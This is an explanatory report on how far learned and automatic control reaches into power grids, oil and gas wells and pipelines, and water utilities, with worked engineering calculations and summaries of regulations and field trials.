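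Sunrun (2026) announced that the two companies' fleets supplied more than 580 MW from about 140,000 batteries during a heatwave on 9 September 2026. The company calls this a record, but 580 MW was the peak and the 2025 figure was a two-hour average, so the real increase is unclear.

The decision to discharge didn't depend on AI. One of the two California programmes started automatically because the day-ahead price exceeded $200 per MWh, and a utility activated the other. Learned software may have helped to manage the individual batteries, but Sunrun's announcement doesn't mention any. T&D World's *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW* reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie of flexible capacity on customers' premises in North America, but doesn't indicate how much of that capacity learned models control.

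In the RAND report *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of flexible demand by simulating one very cold week in Europe with the power-system software PyPSA. In the simulation, load reduction, in which AI runs heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more efficiently, more than doubled energy reserves and lowered average costs by about 10%. Load shifting, which moves consumption to cheaper hours, improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand but hardly changed prices. Combining AI applications didn't always improve the results.

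These results indicate how much flexibility might be worth in a cold week, but they don't show whether a learned controller can deliver it. In the model, a conventional thermostat program that saved the same energy would presumably have the same value. One cold week also can't represent a year, and it probably makes extra reserves look more valuable than a mild week would.

### Learned control on German low-voltage grids

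In Germany, rooftop solar panels, car chargers and heat pumps are straining low-voltage grids, the last stretch of the network before the home. Operators often know little about the state of individual lines in these grids. Several research groups have tried to fill these gaps in knowledge with learned models, and one group controlled batteries in real homes.

AI4Grids, a project led by HTWG Konstanz that ended in December 2023, proposed changes to demand or generation but did not take live control. According to the German trade magazine stadt+werk (2025), learned models estimated the load at points without meters and forecast solar output. A conventional calculation then worked out voltages and currents, and neural networks checked for problems and proposed the changes.

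The article describes this as a closed control loop, but the loop closed in a simulation, because the proposals went to the grid operator as recommendations and back into a digital twin. The main tests used the twin and real measurements in a hardware-in-the-loop laboratory. The project planned a final demonstration in a real environment, according to slides from HTWG Konstanz (2023). The only change the magazine reports in the real network is new measuring equipment at ten sites. Jan Etzel, head of grid operation at the local utility, told NS Energy that the project had simulated grid control.

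In early 2024, two universities in Bielefeld began a field test in Herford, where they put controllers in a local substation and in private homes. Jungh (2023) outlines a design that forecasts the transformer's load for each of the next 24 hours and uses the forecast to plan battery charging. According to ESS News' *Using decentralized AI for grid-friendly charging of battery storage systems* (2024), the home controllers managed charging and discharging, for example by leaving room in the battery for the midday solar peak. Learned software was therefore acting on a live network, at least through its forecasts. But ESS News doesn't report the number of homes or any measured effect on the grid, so the test shows that the arrangement can operate but little about how well it works.

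In a newer simulation study from Aachen, *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026), one learned model detected violations of the grid's limits and another chose how much generation or demand to cut. The system reduced the total size of the violations by 98.9% on a real grid's layout with synthetic future conditions. Measurement noise made almost no difference. Errors in the grid model did more harm, although the controller still dealt with most violations. This sensitivity to model errors matters on grids whose operators know little about individual lines.

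### When 200,000 batteries switch together

If one program switches 200,000 idle batteries to full discharge, it adds

$$200{,}000 \times 5\ \text{kW} = 1{,}000\ \text{MW}$$

to the grid. If the batteries were charging at 5 kW beforehand, the swing is 2,000 MW. For comparison, each reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C in England will produce 1,600 MW.

Fleets of nearly this size exist or are planned. The Californian batteries delivered about 4 kW each in September 2026. In South Africa, the energy management company Plentify plans to combine more than 160,000 home batteries from one manufacturer, as Colthorpe (2026) reports in *Plentify aggregates 2.7GWh of Deye home battery systems into virtual power plant*. At 5 kW each, they would total 800 MW.

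After a sudden surplus, the frequency initially rises at a rate of about

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the surplus and $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning machines. With 50 Hz, 1,000 MW and 150,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy, the frequency rises by 0.17 Hz a second until other equipment responds. Grid operators prepare for sudden changes of this size. EDF describes the unexpected loss of a 1,400 MW cable between Denmark and Britain, when contracted batteries responded within a second. The danger is greater if the grid is already short of fast reserves or the program keeps switching the batteries back and forth.

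Random delays spread the change out over time. The table assumes that each battery picks a random start time within the window, and that somebody stops the program after two minutes so that no more batteries start. The first row is based on a finding by DNV (2025), an engineering consultancy, that small batteries can reach full power within 10 seconds.

| Random delay | Rate of change | Power moved after two minutes |
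|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 MW in about 10 seconds | 1,000 MW |
| Up to 10 minutes | 100 MW a minute | 200 MW |
| Up to 30 minutes | 33 MW a minute | 67 MW |

If nobody stops the program, all three rows end at 1,000 MW. The delay gives other generators time to adjust and people time to intervene, but it doesn't correct the command.

British law requires a random delay for most private car chargers, but not for home batteries. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, the delay is up to 10 minutes by default, and chargers must be capable of up to 30. Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while a charger is providing certain grid services that need a fast response. The delay is therefore absent when an aggregator is most likely to adjust many chargers at once.

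The maximum delay can also be changed remotely, and some companies apply the delays centrally. ev.energy, an aggregator, says it adds them on its platform for charger manufacturers. A fault in that platform could remove the delay from every charger it schedules, but would not affect delays generated inside each charger. The UK government's *Smart charging process evaluation findings report* found gaps in compliance and described the use of random delays as immature, though the rules were still new at the time.

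Devices can also act at the same time without sharing a program. If thousands of owners set their batteries to follow the same tariff, the batteries all react when the price changes. *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging*, from Britain's grid operator NESO, warns that half-hourly prices may cause large, sudden changes in demand for this reason.

Local limits reduce the size of the change. If each inverter (the device that connects a battery to the grid) caps its output at 3 kW, the fleet adds 600 MW instead of 1,000. An inverter can also reduce its output as the frequency rises. If output falls from full at 50.2 Hz to zero at 50.7 Hz, the fleet without the 3 kW cap would supply 800 MW at 50.3 Hz, whatever the central program commanded. However, National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, warned that many similar devices responding in the same way could make the frequency oscillate. Its remedies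 include adjustable dead bands and hysteresis, which means that a device switches back on at a different frequency from the one at which it switched off.

Caps also protect a single street better than random start times do. If 40 homes share a transformer that can carry 150 kW, their batteries could send it 200 kW when all are discharging and the homes use little power. Random start times only delay the overload, while a cap of 3 kW per home limits the total to 120 kW.

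*Large load controllers* sets out the UK government's plan to impose cybersecurity duties on companies that control 300 MW or more of such devices. A company controlling 60,000 home batteries of 5 kW each would reach that threshold. The energy ministry's draft *Scoping Guidance for the Load Control sub-sector* (DESNZ, 2026) counts the maximum load a company is technically able to control, regardless of how much it normally shifts. This is the right measure because a faulty program can shift the full amount.

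## Wells, offshore platforms and pipelines

An offshore platform can run with nobody on board and without AI if a person in a distant control room decides when to open each valve. A platform with a full crew might also have a learned model adjusting its wells. Oil companies often present empty platforms, remote control and AI as parts of one modernisation programme, so it is easy to assume that an empty, remotely controlled platform must also use AI.

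### Empty platforms and distant control rooms

Equinor's Oseberg H platform, which started producing in the North Sea in October 2018, normally has nobody on board. Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018) calls it "fully automatic, unmanned and remote-operated". The platform is very simple, and NS Energy reports that it has no process equipment, living quarters, drilling facilities or helicopter deck. According to *Inside the first fully automated offshore platform*, staff in a control room 8 km away take the necessary actions in an incident, much as operators have done with subsea wells for decades. Operating the platform this way doesn't require a learned model. As of 2025, it was still operated remotely from the Oseberg A platform, and maintenance crews arrived by ship, according to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator.

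In January 2019, Aker BP moved control of its crewed Ivar Aasen platform to Trondheim. About 70 people had worked on the platform in late 2018, including four control-room operators, according to AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land*. The company had built two identical control rooms, one on the platform and one in the city, according to its article *Ivar Aasen now operated from Trondheim*. Operators in Trondheim took over the offshore operators' job, which includes activating work permits and managing the arrival of ships and helicopters.

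Before the move, Havtil was mostly concerned about emergencies. In *Aker BP Ivar Aasen control room solution*, it recorded a breach of the rules on the emergency shutdown system and asked for improvements to the communication and security analyses. In early 2024, an Aker BP executive described the Trondheim control room as the platform's central control room. The platform was still operating in April 2026, when it began processing oil from a neighbouring field, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Aker BP starts oil production from Symra field* (2026).

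Yggdrasil, also an Aker BP project, will use unmanned platforms and remote control on a much larger scale. Its three platforms and several subsea fields will share one control room in Stavanger. Two of the platforms will normally be unmanned. The third, Hugin A, will have a crew for the first few years, after which the company hopes to leave it empty for four weeks out of six. Offshore's *Aker BP switches on power from shore for North Sea Yggdrasil project* reports that the development now has power from shore, and NewsX's *Aker BP* (2026) gives summer 2027 as the target for first production.

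In an interview for *Yggdrasil project sets standard for remote, digital field management* (Beckman, 2024), the executive in charge said that Yggdrasil's control system "is conventional" and would use automated sequences for start-up and shutdown. Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* says that AI agents will work on maintenance and planning from the first day, but that a high degree of autonomy is a long-term ambition. ADIPEC's *Aker BP*, a promotional case study, nevertheless calls Yggdrasil one of the world's first "AI-first, remotely operated oilfields".

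The sequences give the software a lot of control without using machine learning. When an operator presses a button, the software works through a list of steps, such as opening a valve, waiting for the pressure to settle and starting a pump. Havtil (2026) counted about 1,800 of these sequences when it audited Yggdrasil in May 2026, most of them for operating wells. The public version of its report, from which some passages are withheld, doesn't mention a learned controller.

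Havtil found that Aker BP had no proper criteria for developing, testing and using the sequences. The company had tried individual sequences in a simulator but had not tested how operators would cope with several running at once, although two people will eventually run the whole area and deal with its emergencies. A 2025 workload analysis identified high workload as a risk even assuming the new digital tools would work as planned. If a model had learned the steps, operators would have much the same need to follow what several automatic programs are doing.

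Remote control also makes safety depend partly on the communication link. The regulator Havtil warns that losing power or communications could affect operators' ability to monitor the platforms and bring them to a safe state. Aker BP told Havtil that its process shutdown functions do not rely on the process control system, which is the right arrangement. Havtil's *Aker BP Yggdrasil industrial ICT safety instrumented functions* (2026) lists four breaches, including one in the emergency disconnect function, and gives the company until 31 August 2026 to respond.

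### Drilling and steering a well

Drilling uses several closed control loops. For example, an automatic driller controls how hard the bit presses on the rock. If the drill pipe weighs 100 tonnes when it hangs freely and the hook now carries 88 tonnes, the other 12 tonnes rest on the bit. When the weight on the bit falls below the setpoint, the controller lowers the pipe slightly faster. Limits on torque, pump pressure and drilling speed prevent it from simply pushing harder when the bit meets hard rock.

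A learned model might choose the setpoints for the weight on the bit and the rotation speed. One common measure of efficiency is the energy used per volume of rock:

$$E = \frac{W}{A} + \frac{2\pi N T}{A\,v}$$

Here $W$ is the force on the bit, $A$ is the area of the hole, $N$ is the rotation rate, $T$ is the torque and $v$ is the drilling speed. For a hole 21.6 cm wide, with 12 tonnes on the bit, two turns a second, a torque of 8 kN·m and a speed of 20 m an hour, the result is about 500 megajoules per cubic metre. If increasing the weight on the bit to 15 tonnes raises the torque to 9 kN·m and the speed to 26 m an hour, the result falls to about 430. An optimiser would select the second setting, provided it doesn't wear out the bit or make the pipe vibrate.

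Pressure control during drilling needs a faster control loop. Too little pressure at the bottom of the well lets oil or gas enter, and too much can fracture the rock. This pressure comes from the weight of the drilling fluid, friction as the fluid circulates, and a valve at the surface called a choke. Fluid with a density of 1,200 kg per cubic metre contributes 35.3 MPa through its weight in a well 3,000 m deep. If friction adds 1.5 MPa, that part is lost when the crew stops the pumps to attach another length of pipe, so an automatic controller closes the choke enough to replace it. An ordinary physical model is enough for the controller, and the blowout preventer remains a separate last resort.

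Geosteering means adjusting the well's path to follow the rock layer that contains the oil. A steering tool near the bit can hold a target angle by itself. Choosing the angle is harder, because someone has to infer the layer's position from measurements taken behind the bit.

There is usually time for a person to approve that choice. If the bit is 2 m from the edge of the layer and the layer tilts one degree away from the planned path, the bit will leave the layer after about 115 m, which takes nearly six hours at 20 m an hour. A model that interprets the measurements and proposes a new angle is therefore well suited to having a person approve each change. The reasons for removing the geologist have more to do with labour and consistency than with speed.

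### Pumps and gas lift

Many producing wells need a pump or another form of lift to bring oil to the surface, and a pump's controller can run unattended. On a rod pump, the controller measures the load on the rod during each stroke and stops the motor when the pump no longer fills properly. An electric pump at the bottom of the well can instead change speed to hold a target intake pressure, and separate trips stop it if the temperature or current gets too high. A learned model can recognise faults from the pattern of load or current, and it controls the pump indirectly if the controller stops the motor because of its diagnosis. A mistaken stop on one well may lose only a few minutes of production, so owners have little reason to make a person check the diagnosis first.

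Gas lift works by injecting gas into the well to make the column of liquid lighter. Too little gas leaves the liquid heavy, and too much causes friction that holds it back. A made-up well shows the effect:

$$q = 400 + 40g - g^2$$

where $q$ is the oil produced in barrels a day and $g$ is the injected gas in thousands of cubic metres a day. Production peaks at 800 barrels when $g = 20$. Cutting the gas by 30%, to 14, loses 36 barrels a day. But if the well was using too much gas to begin with, say 26, the same percentage cut raises production by about 33 barrels.

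A reduction in gas use doesn't by itself show that the controller is good. A real controller also has to divide limited gas among wells, and the value of extra gas depends on the slope of each well's curve of output against injected gas. A learned model might help because these curves change as the reservoir empties.

### RoboWell

RoboWell is the clearest case here of a learned system that adjusts producing wells. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, uses it with the AI company AIQ and the oilfield services company Halliburton. Oil Review Middle East's *AIQ, Halliburton and ADNOC launch autonomous well control solution* says cloud-based AI algorithms "govern the autonomous process controls" at ADNOC's onshore NEB operation. The system adjusts gas injection rates to keep each well's flow within the desired range. JPT calls it an AI-supported advanced process control platform. That could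 mean anything from a learned policy to learned models inside an ordinary optimiser, but in each case the output is meant to be applied to the equipment.

The number of wells is easy to overstate because the larger published figures are deployment targets. *ADNOC deploys AIQ's world first RoboWell AI solution in offshore operations*, a 2024 company press release on Zawya, reports an initial ten wells at the offshore NASR field and more than 300 scheduled for that year across ADNOC's operations. In its report for 2024, ADNOC planned to expand to more than 500.

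The companies also supply all the results. Zawya's *World's first AI-enabled technology successfully implemented by AIQ and Halliburton*, from 2023, reports 30% less lift gas and 50% fewer "well movements" in the initial project. The later release about NASR says that RoboWell had "already been proven" to deliver savings of up to 30%, which looks like the earlier onshore figure rather than a second success offshore. As with Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, outsiders would need the baseline to judge these figures. For gas lift, they would also need oil production before and after the change.

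An alternating trial like BCOOLER's would help here too. It should include cutting the cloud connection, because a well 130 km offshore needs a local controller that can keep it stable when the link fails.

### How operators run a pipeline

Pipeline operators have controlled pumps and valves remotely for decades. On a liquid pipeline, instruments at each station measure pressure and flow, and the SCADA system sends the readings to a control room. There, a person called the controller can start a pump, open a valve or change a station's pressure setpoint. The station's PLC carries out the command by adjusting the pump speed or a control valve. It also stops the pump, without waiting for the controller, if the pressure goes beyond a fixed limit.

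The same line often carries different products one after another, in what operators call batches. This pipeline holds about 19,600 cubic metres, so at 1,000 cubic metres an hour the boundary between a batch of petrol and the diesel behind it takes 19.6 hours to reach the far end. If the flow drops to 900 cubic metres an hour after ten hours, the boundary arrives about an hour late. Scheduling software recalculates the arrival time, and a density meter confirms that the product has changed before the controller or an automatic sequence switches the flow to another tank. Switching six minutes late would put about 90 cubic metres of diesel into the petrol tank. A machine-learning model that forecasts demand can influence which batches the company sends without controlling any valves.

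Valves have to move with some care. Stopping the flow suddenly creates a pressure wave of approximately

$$\Delta p = \rho\,a\,\Delta v$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the liquid, $a$ is the speed of the wave and $\Delta v$ is the change in flow speed. With a density of 850 kg per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 m a second and a flow speed of 1.4 m a second, the pressure jumps by 1.2 MPa, or 12 times atmospheric pressure. Closing the valve slowly reduces the jump, but the pumps upstream still have to slow down or stop.

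### Looking for a leak

The simplest leak test compares what enters the line with what leaves it. Over a period of time, the unexplained loss is

$$L = V_{in} - V_{out} - \Delta V_{line}$$

The last term is the change in the amount stored in the pipe, which holds more when the pressure rises. Suppose 1,000 cubic metres enter in an hour, 985 leave, and the amount in the pipe rises by 5. That leaves 10 cubic metres missing, or 1% of the flow.

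This might be a leak, or it might be measurement error. If each meter has a typical random error (standard deviation) of 2.5 cubic metres and the estimate of the stored amount has one of 2, the combined error is

$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.1$$

The operator has to choose how large a loss should raise an alarm. The figures in the table are for one test an hour, with errors assumed to be independent and normally distributed.

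| Alarm threshold | False alarms a year | Average wait to detect a 10 m³/h leak |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 m³/h | About 200 | 1.5 hours |
| 12.2 m³/h | About 12 | 3.4 hours |
| 16.2 m³/h | About 0.3 | 16 hours |

With the middle threshold, roughly 34 cubic metres would escape before the first alarm. Real systems do better by combining data from several time periods and modelling how pressure moves through the pipe. They also have problems that the table leaves out, such as a meter that always reads slightly high.

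Suppose this pipeline has a real leak of that size once in 20 years. At 12 false alarms a year, it would have 240 false alarms for every real leak. If every alarm closed the valves, false alarms would shut down the line once a month, with a risk of pressure surges and mixed batches each time, so most operators prefer to send the alarm to a person. But people learn to expect false alarms, and in the 2010 spill at Marshall, Michigan, control-room staff misread real ones.

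A rupture is much easier to recognise. If 600 of the 1,000 cubic metres an hour go missing, the loss is far outside the measurement error, and closing the valves automatically makes more sense.

### Learned detection and compressor control

A learned leak detector can use more information than the volumes entering and leaving the pipe. It might learn to distinguish the pressure changes caused by a pump starting from those caused by a hole in the pipe. It usually outputs an alarm or a probability, and sends no command to the equipment unless someone connects that output to the logic that closes a valve.

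High accuracy on a test set is not enough to justify this connection. A detector that checks the line once a minute and gives a false alarm in one of every 10,000 normal minutes still produces about 53 false alarms a year. Real leaks are also rare, so developers have to rely heavily on simulated leaks or controlled withdrawals of liquid. A useful trial would report the size of the smallest leak the detector found and the number of false alarms per year on a working line, including those during pump starts, batch changes and sensor faults.

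Gas pipelines are better suited to learned control. Compressor stations use fuel or electricity to push the gas along. An optimiser can choose how much each station raises the pressure, while meeting contract pressures at delivery points and staying within what the pipe can withstand. The flow between two stations follows roughly $p_1^2 - p_2^2 = kQ^2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the pressures at the two ends, $Q$ is the flow and $k$ depends on the pipe. Running a section at higher pressure reduces friction losses but makes the upstream compressor work harder, so the cheapest combination of pressures isn't obvious.

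A learned model could replace the slow simulation inside such an optimiser, or forecast the demand it plans for. The optimiser closes the loop only if the stations apply its recommended pressures as setpoints without a person's approval. With or without that approval, a fast local controller still has to prevent surge, a violent reversal of flow that can wreck a compressor in seconds.

### US rules for controllers and valves

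US pipeline rules define a controller as a qualified individual who remotely monitors and controls a pipeline and has operational authority and accountability for that work. Software can't meet this definition. Two nearly identical regulations, 49 CFR 192.631 for gas and 49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids, set out how companies must manage the control rooms where controllers work.

The company must define each controller's authority in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions, and record what one shift hands over to the next. Schedules must allow time for eight hours of continuous sleep. When the company adds or moves equipment in the field, staff must check that the SCADA display matches it. Each year, they must also test the plan for manual operation. Every month, the company must identify safety-related points that have produced false alarms, had their alarms inhibited or carried manually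 entered values for too long. Every year, it must check whether controllers have enough time to analyse and react to the alarms they receive.

These rules do not prohibit automatic commands, so a learned model could send setpoints to a compressor station. The company would still need a controller with authority over the station, and would have to coordinate the change with control-room staff and train them for it. The rules do not require a test of the model's accuracy.

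In April 2022, the federal pipeline safety regulator PHMSA issued a rule requiring rupture-mitigation valves on some pipelines. The rule explicitly allows the valves to close automatically or on a remote command from a controller. It applies mainly to onshore gas transmission and hazardous liquid pipelines at least six inches in diameter that companies build, or replace over a long enough stretch, after 10 April 2023. Companies can use an equivalent technology instead, subject to PHMSA's review. The rule itself doesn't require them to add the valves to older pipelines.

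A company that chooses an automatic valve for a gas line must model the flow in advance and select a pressure setting that will close the valve in time. This requirement is easier to meet with a simple pressure switch than with a neural network, whose response is harder to predict, but it doesn't explicitly exclude machine-learning software.

The valves must close as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes after the operator identifies a rupture. A pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes normally counts as a warning of a possible rupture, and staff then follow written procedures to decide whether one has occurred. The 30-minute limit starts only when they decide that it has. On the example pipeline, a complete break could release up to 500 cubic metres in those 30 minutes at the normal pumping rate, not counting the liquid that drains out afterwards. If the controller first spends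 an hour assuming the warning is another false alarm, the pumps could send out another 1,000 cubic metres. The 10-cubic-metre leak would probably never reduce the pressure enough to trigger the rule.

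## Water and wastewater utilities

Water utilities use much the same equipment as pipelines, but in the United States their owners are far smaller and more numerous. Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, counts more than 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. (He directs cybersecurity work at the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.)

Most US drinking water systems aren't what people would normally call utilities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts anything with at least 15 connections, or at least 25 users for 60 days a year, as a public water system. EDGI's *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* lists 76,410 systems that serve passing visitors, for example at campgrounds, and 16,941 at places such as schools. The other 49,138 are community systems, which supply the same people all year. EPA's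 *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* says community systems serve about 90% of the population.

US water utilities vary enormously in size. fieldsofthought90's blog post *The 50,000 Utility Problem, and What Florida Looks Like From Inside It* cites EPA statistics in which about 4,200 community systems, or 8%, serve more than 82% of customers. That is roughly 58,000 people for the average large system and 1,150 for the average small one. In England and Wales, by contrast, fewer than 20 large companies supply almost everybody, and Singapore has a single national water agency, PUB.

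### How small size limits automation

In MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026), a former White House cyber official says that small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several jobs and rely heavily on contractors. Remote connections let those employees check a distant tank at night, or let a vendor diagnose a pump without driving to it. The controllers are often old, and Hinchman reports that ageing equipment is often incompatible with modern security protocols and may cost more to replace than a small utility can afford.

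A learned controller also saves little at a small plant. Suppose a town treats 1,000 cubic metres of sewage a day, using 0.5 kWh per cubic metre, and pays $0.12 per kWh. Its electricity costs about $22,000 a year, so a 15% saving is worth $3,300, which might not pay for maintaining the extra sensors. A city plant 200 times the size would save about $660,000 a year and could employ people to look after the model.

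Utilities could spread the cost by sharing a model, but their plants have no common design. Different engineers built them at different times, with different tanks, pumps and instruments, so a model trained at one plant needs new data and new tests at the next. A small plant may have little data beyond flow readings and a daily laboratory sample.

In practice, automation ranges from none at all to software that chooses setpoints:

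| Level | How the equipment runs |
|---|---|
| Manual rounds | An operator visits each site, reads the gauges and turns pumps and valves by hand |
| Float switches | A float in the tank starts the pump at a low level and stops it at a high one |
| PLC logic | A local controller starts pumps in turn, paces chemical feed to the flow and raises alarms |
| SCADA with remote control | Operators see many sites on one screen and send commands to them |
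| Optimisation | Software chooses setpoints or pump schedules, for a person to approve or for the PLCs to follow |

One utility can have several of these levels, for example an optimised main plant and a float switch at a remote tank. There seems to be no national count of utilities at each level. EPA's *Community Water System Survey* covers topics such as size, water source, ownership and treatment practices, but provides little information on whether people or automatic controls start the pumps. Estimating the rate of "AI adoption" in US water would require a survey that separates these levels.

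### Air for the bacteria

Wastewater treatment is the most plausible place for learned control in this sector. Bacteria in large tanks convert ammonia into less harmful substances, and they need oxygen to do it. Blowers supply the oxygen and are usually the plant's biggest use of electricity. The oxygen dissolved in the tank changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = k\,(C_s - C) - r$$

where $C$ is the oxygen concentration, $C_s$ is the most the water can hold, $r$ is the rate at which the bacteria use oxygen, and $k$ rises with the airflow. To hold the concentration steady, the blowers have to provide $k = r/(C_s - C)$. If the water can hold 9 mg per litre and the bacteria use 42 mg per litre an hour, a setpoint of 2 mg per litre needs $k = 6$ per hour. A setpoint of 1 mg per litre needs 5.25, or about 12.5% less air if $k$ is proportional to the airflow.

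Bacteria remove ammonia more slowly when they have less oxygen, so a plant can't simply use the lowest oxygen setpoint. Many plants use two control loops, both of which can run on ordinary PID controllers. The outer loop measures ammonia and adjusts the oxygen setpoint, and the inner loop measures oxygen and adjusts the blowers. Zhan and Ikehata (2025), in *Energy-Saving by an FF-FB Control Strategy Using Ammonia as an Indicator*, add a feedforward calculation at a large plant with an ammonia target of 1.0 mg per litre. The calculation estimates how much oxygen is needed as the sewage is treated, so the controller can adjust the blowers before the ammonia rises.

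A learned model could predict the morning peak or the effect of rain, or it could replace the outer loop and choose the oxygen setpoint itself. The ammonia analyser would be the weak point, because a false low reading would cut the air supply, much as the drifting sensor caused the reactor's controller to act on false readings. The tanks hold hours of flow, so an operator has time to notice the error if somebody checks a sample. A fixed oxygen setpoint, such as 2 mg per litre, is a sensible fallback, though it wastes some electricity.

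### Trials at working plants

Heo, Oh and colleagues (2025) make the clearest claim of autonomous control, in *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization*. Their plant treats about 400 cubic metres a day of nitrogen-rich wastewater with bacteria that consume ammonia and nitrite together, so the controller has to keep the two in balance. The team built a mathematical model of the process and used it to calculate an aeration policy, with a method inspired by reinforcement learning. They report that the policy held the ratio of nitrite to ammonia at its target of 1.1 and cut electricity use by 16.7%, saving about $19,700 a year.

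The abstract gives no trial length, baseline or fallback. It is also not entirely clear whether the team measured the saving at the plant or calculated it with the model. A stable ratio is a good sign that the process was working, but it isn't a measurement of the water leaving the plant.

A longer trial took place in Lleida, Spain, at a plant run by Aqualia. *IBM Cognitive Technology Helps Aqualia to Reduce Costs and Save Resources* reports a 13.5% cut in electricity use over a one-year pilot. The software used a constrained Markov decision process, the kind of mathematical problem that reinforcement learning tries to solve. The paper's abstract describes the software as technology for controlling plants, but IBM's project leader says in WaterWorld's *Spanish wastewater “smart plant” cuts energy, sludge and chemical use* that it gives recommendations to the plant's engineers, which puts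 the pilot in advisory mode. If the analysis failed, the engineers could presumably keep running the plant as before.

The largest of these plants serves the equivalent of about 500,000 people. Bernardelli's *Real-time model predictive control of a wastewater treatment plant* describes a field test there of MPC with a neuro-fuzzy model, which combines a neural network with approximate rules. The abstract reports "encouraging results" for energy and effluent quality but gives no figures.

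Other impressive results have little to do with learning. *Methodology for Energy Optimization in Wastewater Treatment Plants. Phase III* (Lozano Avilés, Del Cerro Velázquez and Lloréns Pascual del Riquelme, 2020) reports a reduction of more than 40% in energy use at San Pedro del Pinatar in Spain, but the project had also redesigned parts of the installation. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) claims success in running a "full-scale" plant, but the plant is a standard simulation.

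*Wastewater Membrane Bioreactors*, a review of plants that filter treated sewage through membranes, found no peer-reviewed full-scale study that measured an energy saving from a deployed machine-learning controller in such a plant. The best comparable result was a 20% cut in aeration energy from a conventional process model combined with PI control (PID without the derivative term). If aeration uses half of a plant's electricity, that is a 10% cut overall, not far below the 13.5% at Lleida. As with process plants, a fair test of a learned controller compares it with a well-tuned conventional one.

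### Pumping when power is cheap

A water tower lets a utility choose when to pump. For example, if a town uses 100 cubic metres an hour and its 60 kW pump delivers 200, the pump has to run for 12 hours a day. Electricity might cost $0.06 per kWh for eight hours at night and $0.16 during the other 16. Scheduling software chooses the cheapest hours to pump that keep the tank between its minimum and maximum levels. The battery optimiser described earlier solves nearly the same problem, with stored energy in place of water.

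A day's pumping costs $91 if a float switch spreads it evenly over 24 hours, and $67 if the pump runs all night and for only four hours of the daytime. The cheaper schedule requires the volume of water in the tank to rise and fall by 800 cubic metres, on top of the reserve for fighting fires. If the tank has only 400 cubic metres to spare, the saving is halved. The utility also has to keep the water from standing so long that its chlorine decays.

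Machine learning is most useful for forecasting demand, and the forecast would then control the pump indirectly. Suppose a hot day raises demand to 130 cubic metres an hour for the 16 expensive hours. The town would use 480 cubic metres more than planned, and without a correction the tank could run into its fire reserve. If a low-level float switch starts the pump regardless of the schedule, the error only raises the electricity bill, because the pump runs when power is expensive. All the trials described above concern wastewater treatment, so they give no evidence of how much a learned forecast would save here.

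### Storing a storm in the sewers

Many older cities have combined sewers, which carry rain and sewage in the same pipes and overflow into rivers during storms. The pipes rarely fill evenly. If it rains hard on the east side of a city, the eastern sewer may be about to overflow while a large western pipe has room for another 5,000 cubic metres. Partly closing a gate on the western pipe holds sewage back there and leaves more room at the treatment plant for the flow from the east.

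South Bend, Indiana, has used sensors and automatic valves to manage its sewers for more than a decade. According to its designers, the software allocates capacity in the main sewer through a simulated market that gives fuller branches priority over emptier ones. Engineers wrote this rule rather than training a model to learn it, but the valves move without a person approving each step. A learned rainfall forecast could help the system empty storage before a storm arrives. A gate that stays closed too long can flood basements, so the local controller should open it at a fixed water level regardless of the forecast.

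### Why chemical dosing is different

Utilities have good reason to be more cautious with the chemicals in drinking water than with aeration. Bad aeration wastes electricity or harms a river, but a bad chlorine dose reaches people's taps within hours. Too little chlorine can let germs survive in water that looks normal. Too much can irritate the eyes and stomach, and it produces larger amounts of harmful by-products.

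At a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, a dose of 2 mg per litre requires 200 grams of chlorine an hour. A PLC can add chlorine in proportion to the flow and then correct the dose using a chlorine reading taken downstream. If that reading lags by half an hour, or a dirty analyser reads low, the controller can keep adding chlorine to water that already has enough.

The size of a chemical pump gives limited protection against overdosing, because a pump sized for peak flow can deliver too much when flow is low. A chlorine pump that can supply 4 mg per litre at a peak flow of 400 cubic metres an hour delivers 1,600 grams an hour. At night, when the flow falls to 100 cubic metres an hour, the same pump can supply 16 mg per litre. EPA's limit for chlorine is 4 mg per litre as an annual average. The utility therefore needs a dosing limit that varies with the flow, and an independent analyser that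 stops the pump if the concentration is too high. The same applies to other chemicals, such as the sodium hydroxide whose setpoint caused the alarm at Oldsmar, Florida, in 2021.

It is better to start with AI that advises operators than with AI that controls equipment directly. For example, a model might suggest how much coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, to add to cloudy river water. The operator can test the suggestion in a few jars of that water before changing the dose. The model might save a little coagulant, but that hardly justifies removing the operator.

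### Many owners, the same controllers

Having so many separate systems limits what any one mistake or intruder can reach. Even if 1,000 average small systems stopped at once, the outage would affect about 1.15 million people, fewer than the water utility of a very large city serves. But all 1,000 would need repairs at the same time, and many may depend on the same contractors.

Attacks in the summer of 2026 are relevant to both sides of this argument. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports incidents at utilities in at least seven states from 27 July. The attackers reached two series of Rockwell PLCs directly over the internet and changed their addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor equipment and sometimes could not control it. Some utilities lost pressure or had flooding.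 The FBI also found similar network setups, supplied by third parties, at several of the affected utilities, so utilities with separate owners still shared weaknesses.

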